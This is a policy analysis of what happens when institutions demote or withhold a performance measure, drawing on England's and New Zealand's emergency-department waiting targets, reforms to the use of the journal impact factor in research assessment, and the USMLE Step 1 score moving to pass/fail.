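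Managers could lose their jobs for missing the target. From 2001 the government published a star rating for every NHS trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals). The rating drew on about 50 targets, a few of which counted as key. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror". Managers of badly rated trusts risked public embarrassment as well as dismissal.

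Fines for missing the target came later. According to *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019), a hospital that missed it in any week of 2011–12 paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average emergency patient. The target was 95% by then, so a hospital with 2,000 patients in a week paid nothing if 100 were late, but about $30,300 if 101 were. Payments to family doctors, by contrast, rose gradually with their scores.

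Gruber and his co-authors found a very large spike in patient departures in the last minutes before the four-hour limit. Data from a large American hospital had no such spike. Many English departments had installed computer systems that tracked each patient's time and alerted doctors at three hours, and most employed someone to watch the clock.

### How hospitals gamed the target

The official figures improved quickly. The share of patients spending more than four hours in A&E fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004, although more people were coming. Bevan and Hood report that in 2004–05 the official share leaving within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had left within that time. Patients' faulty memory of their waits seems unlikely to explain the 19-point gap.

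Some hospitals cancelled operations or brought in extra staff for the period when officials measured performance. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could deal with them within four hours. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for anyone they admitted, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

Not all of these practices harmed patients. Extra staff help the patients who come that week, even if they make the week's figures unrepresentative. A queue of ambulances is much worse, because the crews cannot answer other calls. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real.

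### What the target did for patients

The target began everywhere in England at once, and there were no systematic records of waits from before 2004, so researchers had no comparison group or baseline period. Gruber and colleagues instead used the spike, analysing 24.7 million visits by 14.7 million patients to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013.

The economists first fitted a smooth curve to the visits that ended well before or well after four hours, and used it to estimate how many patients would have left in each ten-minute interval without the target. The surplus just before four hours matched the shortfall afterwards, which gave them the number of patients whose visits hospitals had cut short. They then fitted similar curves for admissions and deaths. Patients with long visits tend to be sicker, so moving them to an earlier interval would raise the death rate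 there even if nobody's care changed. The economists adjusted for this and treated the remaining difference as the effect of the target.

Visits were 21 minutes shorter on average for patients in the affected range, and 59 minutes shorter for those whose visits hospitals had shortened to meet the limit. The probability of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, about 12%, but the extra admissions brought no detectable increase in treatment on the wards. Hospitals seem to have admitted many of these patients to end their measured wait before the limit. The extra admissions still cost the government money, and total spending on these patients over 30 days rose by about 5%.

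Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. The effect shrank to about 3% after a year. If it lasted only a year, each year of life gained cost about $43,000, slightly more than Britain's health service normally considers good value. The journal version, by Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), gives the same estimates for waiting times and 30-day deaths.

Either faster care or the extra admissions could have saved these lives, so the economists compared groups of patients to distinguish the two. The target shortened visits most for people with the most serious diagnoses, and their death rate fell most, although their admissions rose no more than other people's. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions, but its effect on deaths was about the same. Both results suggest that faster care saved the lives. According to a summary by the IFS, a British economic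 research institute, deaths fell most among patients with sepsis, stroke and other vascular conditions, where prompt treatment matters, and there was no effect for several cancers.

The estimate assumes that hospitals did not pick healthier patients to hurry. The hurried patients were similar to the others in age and in how often they arrived by ambulance, but they had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. A more serious limitation is that the data measure waits only from when a patient enters the department. If someone was harmed while waiting in an ambulance outside, or because that ambulance was stuck there, the method would not attribute the harm to the target.

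This estimate is useful to a government considering demoting the target because it isolates the effect of the incentive. It compares hospitals under the target with the same hospitals, staff and computers if the four-hour mark suddenly stopped mattering. Over a longer period, a hospital might also cut the staff it had hired to meet the target.

### A lower percentage and a wider dashboard

The first attempt to loosen the target came in June 2010, when a new coalition government cut it from 98% to 95%. The health secretary, Andrew Lansley, had proposed abolishing the target (Black, 2022, *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*). The cut let hospitals keep 5% of patients past four hours, up from 2%, but it left most of the pressure in place. Managers, doctors and regulators told Gruber and his co-authors that hospitals cared more about the four-hour limit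 than the exact percentage, and tried every day to get as many patients out in time as they could.

In April 2011 the government went further and made the target one of several indicators in a quality dashboard, according to *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care*. Another indicator was the time until a patient saw a clinician who could decide on treatment. This was formally closer to a real demotion, but hospitals that missed the target still paid fines. Gruber and his co-authors studied only visits from the two years after the dashboard began, and they still found the spike at four hours. The spike should have faded if doctors had been treating the limit as one consideration among several.

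Keeping the target in force did not ensure that hospitals met it, either. *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* reports that they have not reached 95% nationally since July 2015. Attendances rose from 21.5 million in 2011–12 to 22.9 million in 2015–16.

### Ten measures instead of one

In June 2018 the prime minister asked Stephen Powis, the national medical director of the NHS, to review its waiting-time standards. In *Clinically-led Review of NHS Access Standards*, Powis (2019) objected that the four-hour rule applied to every patient regardless of condition and did not account for anything that happened after the limit. A hospital gained nothing by hurrying someone who had already waited five hours. Doctors could by then also treat some conditions, such as asthma attacks, without an overnight stay, but the treatment might take longer than four hours, so the rule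 gave them a reason to admit these patients unnecessarily.

By 2021 the review had settled on ten measures, listed in NHS England's *Clinically led review of urgent and emergency care standards* (2021). They included ambulance response times, the number of patients who spent more than 12 hours in A&E, separate average times for patients admitted and those sent home, and "critical time standards" for emergencies such as strokes and heart attacks.

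An average reflects changes in waiting times that leave the four-hour figure unchanged. Suppose nine patients each spend two hours in A&E and a tenth spends 22. The average is four hours, and 90% of patients meet the limit. If the hospital gets the tenth patient out after 12 hours, the average falls to three hours but the four-hour figure stays at 90%. But according to Nuffield Trust's *What will the proposed A&E waiting time targets mean for patients?*, a hospital could improve its average by dealing only with very long waits, and most patients would notice little difference. The think tank also warned that the public might see new standards as watering down care.

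In a public consultation, 67% of those who answered the relevant questions agreed with replacing the target, and 80% said a set of measures would be more helpful than one. But the online survey drew only 354 responses, and the respondents were clearly not typical: 95% said they knew what the existing target was, compared with 21% in an earlier national poll. Patients and members of the public were also less enthusiastic than professionals, with 34% preferring a single measure, against 8% of people from NHS trusts.

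The consultation also asked about combining the ten measures, which were intended to replace a single one, into a composite, and 78% of respondents supported the idea. Officials had not proposed how well hospitals should do on any of the measures, because setting those levels required agreement across government.

### Fourteen trusts without the target

From May 2019, 14 hospital trusts tried the new measures, and NHS England stopped monitoring those trusts on the four-hour target. The trusts had agreed to take part, though officials chose a mix of rural and urban areas and included both strong and weak performers. Since other trusts stayed on the target, the test was a natural experiment. Powis compared the first four months with the six weeks before, and used 19 other trusts as a control group.

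| Measure, in major A&E departments | Test trusts, before | Test trusts, during | Control trusts, before | Control trusts, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per week spending over 12 hours | 662 | 545 | 1,268 | 1,201 |
| Share of patients admitted | 32.2% | 30.7% | 31.0% | 30.6% |
| Average time, patients admitted | 315 min | 312 min | 310 min | 308 min |
| Average time, patients not admitted | 181 min | 190 min | 179 min | 180 min |

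The share of patients admitted fell by 1.1 percentage points more in the test trusts than in the control group, and visits by patients who were not admitted lengthened by 8 minutes more. Most of the change in visit length was in visits of around four hours. Gruber and his co-authors had estimated that the target shortened visits and increased admissions, and removing it had the opposite effects. This is good evidence that the limit had led doctors to admit people who could have gone home.

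Powis thought an extra hour or two in A&E was better than a night in hospital, and for many patients it surely was. The mortality findings give some cause for concern about longer visits, but the mortality benefit was greatest for the most seriously ill, and in the early test the patients who spent extra minutes in A&E were those whom hospitals sent home.

Later reports were less favourable. An analysis in *Waiting times got worse at trusts that dropped A&E target*, published by the health managers' trade journal HSJ, suggested that admitted patients waited longer on average at the test trusts than at those that kept the target. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), the professional body for emergency doctors, agreed in NHS Providers' *The clinically led review of NHS access standards in England* that the last-minute rush of admissions had eased, but said that crowding had worsened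 once hospital boards no longer had to report on performance. On that account, the target's main benefit may have been to make senior managers pay attention to A&E.

The test ended in May 2023, and the 14 trusts began reporting four-hour figures again in June. NHS England's *Impact of CRS Field Testing on A&E Timeseries* (2023) estimates that leaving these trusts out would have raised the national figure by at most 0.2 percentage points in the 18 months before the test, and that their return lowered it by 0.7 points.

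NHS England called the effect minimal, which is reasonable for the national figure but understates the change at the 14 test trusts. In June 2023 these trusts dealt with 168,000 of their 247,700 patients within four hours, or 67.8%. NHS England's growth figures imply about 2.2 million attendances nationally that month, so the 14 trusts had roughly 11% of the total. For a group of that size to lower the national rate by 0.7 points, its own rate must be about 6 points below that of other hospitals (0.7 ÷ 0.11). Before the test, the gap had averaged less than 1 point and had never exceeded 2. The test trusts therefore seem to have lost about 5 points relative to other hospitals.

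The pandemic began midway through the test and may have affected these trusts differently from the rest. Two of them had merged with neighbouring trusts, so the group had changed slightly by the time it returned to the target. June 2023 was also their first month back on the target, and they may have needed time to readjust. Officials had stopped monitoring the trusts' four-hour rate during the test to avoid influencing them, so nobody can calculate a national figure that includes them or use the rate to tell whether the gap opened before or after the pandemic.

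A lower four-hour rate is also to be expected at hospitals that no longer had to aim for it. It does not show that their patients fared worse, and NHS England published no deaths or other health outcomes with these figures. Researchers could link visits at the 14 trusts to death records, as Gruber and his co-authors did for the whole country, and compare the results with those of similar hospitals that stayed on the target.

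### Why ministers kept the limit

In September 2022, Thérèse Coffey, then health secretary, ruled out changing the target, according to the Nuffield Trust. Later that year, HSJ reported that ministers had effectively abandoned the set of measures meant to replace it. Ministers and senior NHS figures thought the measures were too confusing for patients and for a government that had to hold the service to account.

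A minister can promise patients that a visit will take no more than four hours, and each patient can check whether that promise was kept, but a patient can't tell from one visit whether a hospital met a target for average waits. The limit also had political value. NHS Providers, which represents trusts, notes that when waits fell in the 2000s, the public and politicians saw a clear return on the extra spending.

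Public support for this particular limit is harder to establish. Few people in the national poll could say what the limit was, and 70% found an average waiting time easy to understand, more than for any other option. Ministers may have cared less about what people understood than about how the decision would look. Hospitals were far below 95% by 2022, so dropping the target then would have made the government seem to be hiding its failure.

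Research on deaths also influenced the decision. A study of two years of English records, published in early 2022, found that patients who waited a long time for a bed were more likely to die, and HSJ reported that it had caused alarm in government. RCEM estimated one death for every 72 patients who waited 8 to 12 hours. Black concluded that the target was clinically important and should stay. The study strongly supports reducing long waits, but the four-hour figure counts a five-hour wait the same as a 15-hour one. The number of patients waiting more than 12 hours, one of the ten rejected measures, would have measured the danger more directly.

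### A lower target and new league tables

Ministers kept the four-hour standard but asked hospitals to meet it for only 76% of patients for the time being. RCEM (2023) welcomed the clarity but feared that hospitals would hurry patients with minor problems and neglect those who needed a bed. The arithmetic supports this concern, since 24% of visits in the data Gruber and his co-authors used ended in admission to the same hospital. A hospital with that mix of patients could reach 76% by getting everyone else out within four hours, even if no admitted patient reached a ward in time. To reach 95%, it would have to find a bed within four hours for at least 19 of every 24 admitted patients.

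The government has since raised the target in small steps. *CIU Evidence brief ED time based targets*, from the Australian health agency ACI, records an expectation of 78% for 2024–25. NHS England kept 78% as the goal for March 2026 and in October 2025 set a goal of 82% for March 2027.

Public ranking of trusts also returned in September 2025, when NHS England began publishing league tables based partly on four-hour performance. The tables resemble the star ratings of 2001, published scores that put managers under pressure to meet the target.

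Official accounts of the results in 2026 differ in tone. NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) celebrated the number of patients dealt with in four hours. That number can reach a record even when the percentage is mediocre, because more people are coming. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, was less impressed and titled its report *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*. In November, The Health Foundation's *Urgent and emergency care already experiencing record demand ahead of difficult winter* (2026) pointed to further pressure, which will make any effect of the league tables hard to isolate.

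### New Zealand drops its targets and brings them back

From 2009 New Zealand had a national target that 95% of emergency department patients should leave the department within six hours. By 2012 every health district had met it or come very close, according to *New Zealand's emergency department target*. Districts faced no formal sanctions, but the health minister and officials put considerable pressure on them. Some hospitals responded as English ones had. ACI cites a study of four sites that found staff stopping the clock early and moving patients to short-stay units or observation beds.

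A Labour-led government dropped the national health targets in 2018, and a broader set of Health System Indicators later replaced them. The National Party returned to power in late 2023 and announced five targets in March 2024, including the old emergency target of 95% within six hours. The Ministry of Health's *Five targets for the health system* says that these targets replaced the indicators. Lakes DHB's *Health targets* explains that the new targets took effect on 1 July 2024 and that the government aims to meet them by 2030, with a milestone for each year.

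Waits had become much longer by then. In the last quarter before the targets took effect, 71.2% of patients left within six hours, according to Scoop's *Positive Progress On Government Health Targets*. The demotion may not have caused this. England's four-hour rate also fell, from about 95% in the early 2010s to about 74% in June 2023, even though most English hospitals were on the target throughout. Both countries had a pandemic and growing pressure on their hospitals. New Zealand dropped its targets everywhere at once, so no hospitals kept them to serve as a comparison.

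The figures have improved modestly since the target returned. The share within six hours reached 73.9% in April to June 2025, according to the governing National Party's *Health targets* (2025). That was 2.7 points higher than a year earlier but, as the public broadcaster RNZ (2025) noted, just short of the first milestone of 74%. In October to December 2025 the share was 74.2%, up from 72.1% a year before, according to the National Party's *Health targets delivering for New Zealanders* (2026).

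The target may explain some of the improvement, but the rate had already risen from 70.1% to 71.2% in the quarter before the target took effect. Hospitals might have started early, since the government had announced the target in March, or the rise might have been seasonal. At 2.7 percentage points a year, New Zealand would need almost eight years from mid-2025 to reach 95%, but the government has allowed about five.

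Bringing the target back was easy, partly because New Zealand still had figures on emergency waits and could set a baseline at once. It also suited the new government, whose ministers could present the targets as a break with their predecessors and announce results every quarter. Health agencies now publish national and regional results quarterly so that people can see how their local hospital is doing, according to the prime minister's department's factsheet *Shorter stays in emergency departments* (DPMC, 2026).

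## Asking evaluators to disregard the journal impact factor

Universities and research funders don't control the journal impact factor, which a private company, Clarivate, calculates each year for thousands of scientific journals. They can't change it or stop its publication, whereas England's health department could lower its own waiting-time target and Wales could stop publishing its own league tables. Anyone on a hiring committee can look up a journal's impact factor, and many know it by heart. Reformers have therefore relied mainly on asking the people who judge scientists to disregard it.

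### What the number measures

A journal's impact factor for 2016 is:

impact factor = citations in 2016 to items the journal published in 2014–15 ÷ research articles and reviews it published in 2014–15

In *The Journal Impact Factor*, Larivière and Sugimoto (2018) recalculated the impact factor of the biology journal *Cell*. They divided 26,570 citations by 869 articles and reviews and got 30.6, close to the official 30.4. The citation count includes citations to editorials, letters and news items, but the item count leaves those pieces out, which raises the impact factor of journals that publish many of them. If only citations that clearly belong to articles and reviews were counted, *Nature*'s impact factor would fall from 40.1 to 33.2.

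People usually read the impact factor as the number of citations a typical paper in the journal receives. It is closer to an average, and a few very popular papers can pull an average far above the typical value. Here are two invented journals with ten papers each:

| Journal | Citations to each paper | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7, 80 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 | 5 |

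Journal A has twice the impact factor of journal B. But if a committee compares one paper from each, B's paper has more citations in 75 of the 100 possible pairings. Only one of A's papers reaches A's average citation count.

Real journals show the same pattern in a less extreme form. Larivière and Sugimoto found that in most journals roughly 30% of papers reach the journal's impact factor, and that at least half do so in only 1.3% of journals. Impact factors also vary by field for reasons unrelated to quality. Mathematics journals averaged 1.0 and biomedical journals 3.5, largely because mathematicians cite fewer papers and older ones.

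### How it came to decide careers

Eugene Garfield, whose institute first published a full set of journal citation figures in the 1970s, wanted to help librarians choose subscriptions and researchers find the right journal for a paper. Universities and governments later used the figures to evaluate researchers. *The Leiden Manifesto* (Hicks, Wouters and colleagues, 2015) reported that several universities based promotion partly on how many articles a candidate had in "high-impact" journals, and that some paid a bonus for any paper in a journal with an impact factor above 15. In China, a single paper in *Nature* or *Science* could earn its author up to 20 times an average annual salary.

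The journal impact factor takes almost no effort to look up, and a committee can apply it to work that none of its members understands. *China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022) reports that many Chinese scholars also thought it fairer than the opinions of colleagues, which they suspected depended on seniority and personal connections.

It also corrected the faults of counting papers. In the 1990s Australia funded universities largely by the number of papers they published, and by 2000 each paper in a refereed journal brought in about 800 Australian dollars. Output rose, but the extra papers appeared in less-cited journals. A funder that gives more credit for papers in better-cited journals removes the reward for publishing any paper in whatever journal will take it. China's reward schemes moved from paying for each paper towards paying by the journal's rank.

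Once careers depended on the impact factor, some editors manipulated it. Larivière and Sugimoto describe the editor of a soil science journal who also handled papers for other journals. Across 82 manuscripts he suggested 622 extra references, nearly all to his own journal, whose impact factor rose from 3.1 to 8.1 in a year. In one survey of nearly 7,000 scholars, a fifth said an editor had pressed them to add irrelevant references to the editor's journal.

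### Three documents, two kinds of request

A group of journal editors and publishers met in San Francisco in December 2012 and drew up the *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA). Its first recommendation is against using journal-based metrics to measure an article's quality, assess a scientist's contribution, or decide on hiring, promotion or funding. Signatories may still use figures for individual articles, such as a paper's citation count.

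The Leiden Manifesto, which five specialists in research metrics published in *Nature* in 2015, lists ten principles for using numbers well. The first is that numbers should support expert assessment and never replace it. Others are to adjust for differences between fields, to use several indicators because a single one invites gaming, and to let researchers check their own data. The manifesto does not ban the impact factor, but it recommends printing it to one decimal place instead of three, since small differences between journals mean nothing.

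The third document is a 2022 European agreement administered by the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA). Its members promise to base assessment mainly on peer review, to abandon "inappropriate uses" of journal metrics, and to keep university ranking criteria out of decisions about individual researchers. CoARA's *The Commitments* defines "inappropriate" to include any assessment of a piece of work by metrics of the venue that published it, which leaves little room for using the impact factor to judge a paper.

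| Document | Impact factor, when judging a person or paper | Other numbers |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Ruled out | Article-level figures may be used |
| Leiden Manifesto | May inform experts, but not decide | Several indicators, adjusted for field |
| CoARA | Ruled out | May support peer review |

The Leiden Manifesto would make the impact factor an advisory metric, while DORA and CoARA would remove it from decisions about individuals. A ban is easier to apply in a meeting, because the chair can stop anyone who mentions the number. If evaluators may consider the number, nobody can tell when it has started to determine their decision. But a ban does not hide the journal's name, which appears in every publication list, and an experienced biologist already knows that *Cell* outranks most of its rivals. DORA is less strict about journal names, advising funders and universities to make clear that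 a paper's content is "much more important" than the identity of the journal.

### Signatures and written rules

By July 2017 nearly 13,000 people and 900 organisations had signed DORA. In *CoARA by numbers*, Pölönen and Rushforth counted 450 European universities and colleges among CoARA's signatories in August 2025. These made up only 13% of the 3,439 in their data, but included 52% of those in the Leiden Ranking, a list of research-intensive universities. Many of the universities where journal prestige matters most have therefore committed to the reform, at least formally. CoARA's members must report their progress to one another, but they set their own pace and write their own rules.

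*Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) examines 532 policies for promotion to full professor, from universities and government agencies in 121 countries. It weights the results by the number of researchers in each country. About 62% of policies mentioned the number of publications, 43% mentioned whether the journals appear in a recognised index, and 27% mentioned citations. Policies covering 11% of candidates explicitly warned against misusing such figures.

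Times Higher Education's *Global South professorial promotions ‘rely too much on metrics’* reports that 73% of universities' own policies in the Global South mentioned journal indexing, against 11% in the Global North. The declarations therefore have their strongest following where written rules mention journal indexes least. However, when Lim and colleagues left out the ten countries with the largest research systems, the overall differences between North and South in reliance on output metrics were no longer statistically significant.

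These documents show which criteria a university recognises, but not how much weight a committee gives them. Lim and colleagues recorded only whether each criterion was present. They collected the policies between 2016 and 2023 to compare places, so their results do not establish whether universities changed their rules after signing anything.

In 2023 the biology journal *eLife* stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review and began publishing the reviews alongside them. Clarivate would not index the whole journal on those terms, and *eLife* gave up its impact factor to keep the new model. More than 100 institutions and funders then confirmed in a survey that they would still recognise its papers, according to UKSG's *Over 100 institutions and funders confirm recognition of eLife papers* (2025). But *eLife* ran the survey itself, and institutions that disagreed had little reason to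 reply. Comparing submissions before and after the change would be a better test, because it would show whether researchers believed the assurances.

### What committee members do

The most direct recent evidence on committees comes from *A survey of how biology researchers assess credibility* (Hrynaszkiewicz, 2026). In it, 485 biologists who had served on a grant, hiring or promotion committee in the previous two years answered questions about how they normally judge whether a candidate's research is credible.

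| Method of judging credibility | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Reputation of the journal | 48% |
| Journal impact factor | 19% |
| At least one of journal reputation, impact factor, and reputation of the author or laboratory | 57% |

Only 1–2% of respondents relied on reputation or the impact factor alone for any given aspect of credibility. Most also examined the methods, the figures and the research itself. So most respondents seem to treat the journal as one input to judgement, which is consistent with the Leiden Manifesto but gives the journal more weight than DORA would allow.

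The gap between 48% and 19% is consistent with the worry that evaluators barred from using the impact factor will rely on the journal's name instead. Committee members may have given up the impact factor but kept their opinion of the journal. They may also have always thought in terms of reputation, or they may know that they are not supposed to admit to using the impact factor. The survey has no earlier round for comparison, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

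The answers date from May to July 2022, just as the European agreement appeared, so they don't measure its effects. The sample was also self-selected. About 77% of respondents came from the mailing lists of PLOS, a publisher of open-access journals, which had emailed nearly 177,000 addresses. People who answer a survey about research assessment from such a publisher probably care more about reform than most of their colleagues. If so, the true use of journal reputation among biologists could be higher than 48%.

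### China orders its universities to stop

Unlike DORA, which could only ask for signatures, China's government could issue orders. It targeted "SCI worship", the practice of judging scientists by papers in journals that the Science Citation Index (SCI) covers. Five national bodies had already told universities in 2018 not to misuse such indicators, with little effect. Then, early in the pandemic, Chinese scientists published evidence in a foreign journal that the coronavirus passed between people, and local health workers learned of it from the paper. According to Shu and colleagues, the public anger that followed triggered a tougher reform.

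In February 2020 the science and education ministries issued two documents, one a set of guidelines for universities and the other a more detailed set of trial regulations, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Chinese Policy Could Reshape Global STM Publishing* (2020). Under the new rules, institutions had to:

- stop hiring or promoting researchers solely by the number of their papers or citations;
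- stop using indexed papers as a direct basis for awarding professional titles;
- stop paying bonuses for publications;
- judge researchers by a few "representative works", at least a third of them, in principle, from Chinese journals.

Research-intensive universities had until 31 July to rewrite their policies. Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020) reported that institutions would lose funding for special projects if they kept rewarding indexed papers.

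Under these rules, a university could no longer pay a researcher for a paper, but the word "solely" still allowed it to count papers when evaluating researchers, as long as it also considered something else. The one-third rule added a new quota based on where papers appear. Zhang and Sivertsen thought this quota should vary by field, since research on a local problem and research in physics have different readers.

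All 31 provincial-level governments responded within a year. Shu and colleagues found that 15 forwarded the ministries' documents, while 16 issued their own. None of the 16 named an alternative to the index. Peer review was the obvious candidate, but it takes time, and many Chinese researchers distrusted it because of the influence of personal relationships. Provincial officials were also used to carrying out detailed instructions from above, but this time the ministries had given them only general principles.

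According to Shu and colleagues, some universities kept rewarding indexed papers by giving each one a score and converting the scores into salary at the end of the year. The ban on direct payments did not cover this. The work Shu and colleagues cite appeared in 2017, three years before the ban, so it is better evidence that such schemes existed than that universities adopted them to get around the ban.

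The education ministry also pushed less hard than the other ministry. It continued to promote its Double First Class programme, which gives selected universities extra money and uses citation-index data to choose them. Shu said in Times Higher Education's *China’s promised research reform ‘little more than PR exercise’* (2022) that senior education officials had themselves advanced because of paper counts and ranking results. A university president would therefore be taking a risk by obeying the order in full.

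Shu and colleagues also note that Chinese authors published a record 590,649 indexed papers in 2020. This is weak evidence that the order failed, because most of those papers must have been well under way before it was issued, and the index was adding journals. According to Tang Li, a science policy researcher at Fudan University, the order aimed to stop inappropriate publishing and citation, not to reduce international publishing.

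Evidence on hiring and promotion since then is scarce, although China's journal tiers provided an ideal cutoff for testing whether decisions changed. From 2004, the library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sorted journals into four tiers, which universities used to identify good papers. Researchers could check whether any jump in authors' chances of promotion at the edge of the top tier shrank after 2020. Comparing provinces would be less useful, since the 16 that wrote their own documents added nothing of substance.

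On 27 March 2026 the academy's library announced that it would no longer update or publish its tiered journal ranking. Xu (2026), in *China's Journal Reclassification Reform*, calls this a permanent termination. Xu, who works at the academy's research evaluation centre and sits on DORA's steering committee, attributes the decision partly to a wish to weaken "journal centrism". Readers can still consult the old editions, as XJTLU Library told its staff and students in its *Notice on Accessing the CAS Journal Ranking* (2026).

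Substitutes were available almost at once. Six days before the academy's announcement, the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a data company released a list of more than 7,000 approved journals in medicine and the life sciences. Xinhua's *China releases global high-quality journal list for medicine, life sciences* (2026) described it as a reference for researchers. The XinRui ranking also sorts journals into tiers, and Tech Science Press' *TSP Journals Achieve Higher Rankings in 2026 XinRui Journal Rankings* already advertises the publisher's places in it, which suggests that publishers expect authors to care about the new tiers. It is unknown whether promotion committees have adopted them, but Xu expects universities to use "flexible transitional benchmarks" while they develop their own criteria, and a ready-made list would be the easiest benchmark to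 adopt.

### Why evaluators still look at the journal

Committees are short of time. If 100 people apply for a post and each submits five papers, reading every paper for half an hour takes 250 hours. Reading the papers of a shortlist of six takes 15 hours. The journal's name is therefore likely to matter most in the first cut, when members choose the shortlist and rarely record their reasons. China's limit on representative works reduces the reading for each applicant, but not the number of applicants.

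Lack of time does not explain everything. Most of the biologists in the survey did look at methods and figures, but many were unhappy with what they could learn from them. While 90% thought it very or extremely important to judge whether research is credible, only 38% were very or extremely satisfied with their ability to do so. Spotting signs of fabrication or plagiarism was very or extremely important to 84%, but only 20% were very or extremely satisfied with their ability to do it. An extra hour with a paper will not necessarily reveal invented data, so a committee member may trust a journal that is supposed to have checked.

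Waltman (2025), in *Assessment reform and publishing reform need to go hand in hand*, attributes the missing information to most journals keeping their peer reviews secret. Two or three experts may write several pages on a paper's strengths and weaknesses, but a hiring committee learns only that the journal accepted it. Waltman, who studies research metrics at Leiden University and is one of the five people who wrote the Leiden Manifesto, wants journals to publish the reviews so that committees can use them. He also warns that reviewers are already overburdened and that assessment by peer review will require more reviewers.

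The lack of a replacement is the best-supported explanation for slow change. It accounts for both the dissatisfaction in the survey and the empty provincial documents in China. It also suggests that committees would rely less on the journal's name if they had access to good public reviews. *eLife* papers now come with such reviews, so a university could test this by giving two committees the same applications and including the reviews for only one.

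University rankings and employers elsewhere also sustain the old system, though mainly by influencing the researchers whom committees judge. A young researcher whose university ignores the impact factor may need a job at one that uses it, and so has good reason to aim for a prestigious journal anyway. Lim and colleagues warn that differences between national systems make it harder to move between countries. The need to find work elsewhere explains why researchers still pursue prestigious journals better than it explains why a committee free to ignore the journal would still consider it. Rankings put more direct pressure on university managers, particularly where governments tie funding to them, as China does.

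### The case for keeping journal information

A journal's decision to publish a paper is some evidence of the paper's quality. Suppose 100 papers are submitted to one journal, and 20 of them are excellent. The journal accepts 10 of the excellent papers and, by mistake, 4 of the other 80. Of the 14 papers it publishes, 71% are excellent, compared with about 12% of the 86 it rejects. A committee with no time to read the papers would do much better by favouring those published in this journal than by choosing at random. The journal is especially useful as a guide to recent papers, which have had no time to collect citations.

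Committees should not let the journal decide, because in the same example half of the 20 excellent papers had to appear elsewhere, and a committee that insisted on this journal would reject all of their authors. The calculation also assumes that the journal's reviewers are good at their job. If they had accepted 6 excellent papers and 8 others, only 43% of the journal's papers would be excellent.

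It is hard to measure how well real journals select papers, because publication in a prestigious journal itself attracts citations. Larivière and Sugimoto describe an earlier comparison of identical papers published in two journals, in which the copy in the journal with the higher impact factor received twice as many citations on average. The link between a journal's impact factor and the citations of its papers has also weakened since the mid-1990s. An imperfect signal can still be worth consulting, however. Larivière and Sugimoto acknowledge a continuing debate among specialists, in which Waltman and his colleague Vincent Traag have argued that the skewed distribution of citations does not by itself make it a statistical error to apply the impact factor to single papers.

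In June 2021, Utrecht University announced that it would drop the impact factor from its hiring and promotion decisions, as part of a national Dutch programme called Recognition and Rewards that also gives more credit for teaching, leadership and teamwork. In July, more than a hundred academics objected in an open letter. They feared that assessments would become arbitrary without measurable standards and that Dutch science would fall behind internationally. Other researchers, many of them early in their careers, replied that relying on metrics had itself harmed science, and that a broader view of good work would strengthen it.

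The fear of arbitrary decisions is reasonable, because panels reading the same file can disagree in a way that panels looking up the same number cannot. But that agreement is useful only if the number is a good guide to the work, and the impact factor is a poor guide to a single paper. A university could measure how much consistency it loses by having two committees independently review some of the same files. If they chose very different people, it could try larger committees or more specific criteria before returning to the impact factor.

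The international worry is harder for any one university to address, because it can change how its own committees treat an applicant but cannot promise that the next employer will do the same. In the survey of biologists, nearly half of respondents considered the journal's reputation. Since 43% worked in Britain or the European Union and 38% in the United States, their answers give some idea of what a Dutch applicant would face abroad.

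## Withholding a test score from those who select

Members of a hiring committee can promise to disregard a journal's prestige, but they still see its name on every publication list. An institution that controls a score doesn't have to rely on such promises, because it can withhold the score from selectors. This prevents them from deciding for themselves how much the score matters, as they could if they were only asked to give it less weight, but they can still look for another number that provides much the same information.

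Application readers at the University of California's Berkeley campus used to see test scores as soon as they opened a file. For students applying in late 2019, the admissions director, Olufemi Ogundele, moved the scores to the end of the form, because people who read files in bulk look for what they expect to find. In 2020 the university's governing board, the Regents, voted to stop considering scores at all. At most of the selective campuses, the share of Black, Latino and American Indian students among those admitted rose when the scores were removed. At Berkeley it rose a year earlier, just after the form changed, according to *University of California admissions and the SAT* (Rothstein 2026). Ogundele changed other procedures too, so the new layout may not explain the whole rise, but the timing suggests that making a score harder to notice can have some of the effect of withholding it.

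### Medicine hides one score and keeps another

American medical graduates train in hospital programmes called residencies. They also take the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Step 1 mostly covers the science behind medicine, and Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK) covers its use with patients. Licensing boards mainly need to know whether a candidate passed, but Step 1 also produced a three-digit score, which residency programmes with many applicants and few places used as a filter.

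The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which matches graduates to residencies, used to ask programme directors for the score on each exam below which they generally refused an interview and the score above which they almost always offered one. NRMP (2021) explained this when it dropped the question. In two surveys of orthopaedic surgery directors, 83% and 94% said they screened applicants by Step 1, according to *Rate of USMLE Step 2 CK Scores Included on Orthopedic Surgery Applications*.

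The federation of state medical boards and the testing organisation that own the USMLE announced in February 2020 that its Step 1 exam would become pass/fail. *Pass/Fail Score Reporting for USMLE Step 1* (2020) recounts critics' complaints that the score counted for too much in choosing residents, harmed students' well-being and shaped what medical schools taught. The change took effect on 26 January 2022, but Step 2 CK kept its three-digit score (USMLE, 2021).

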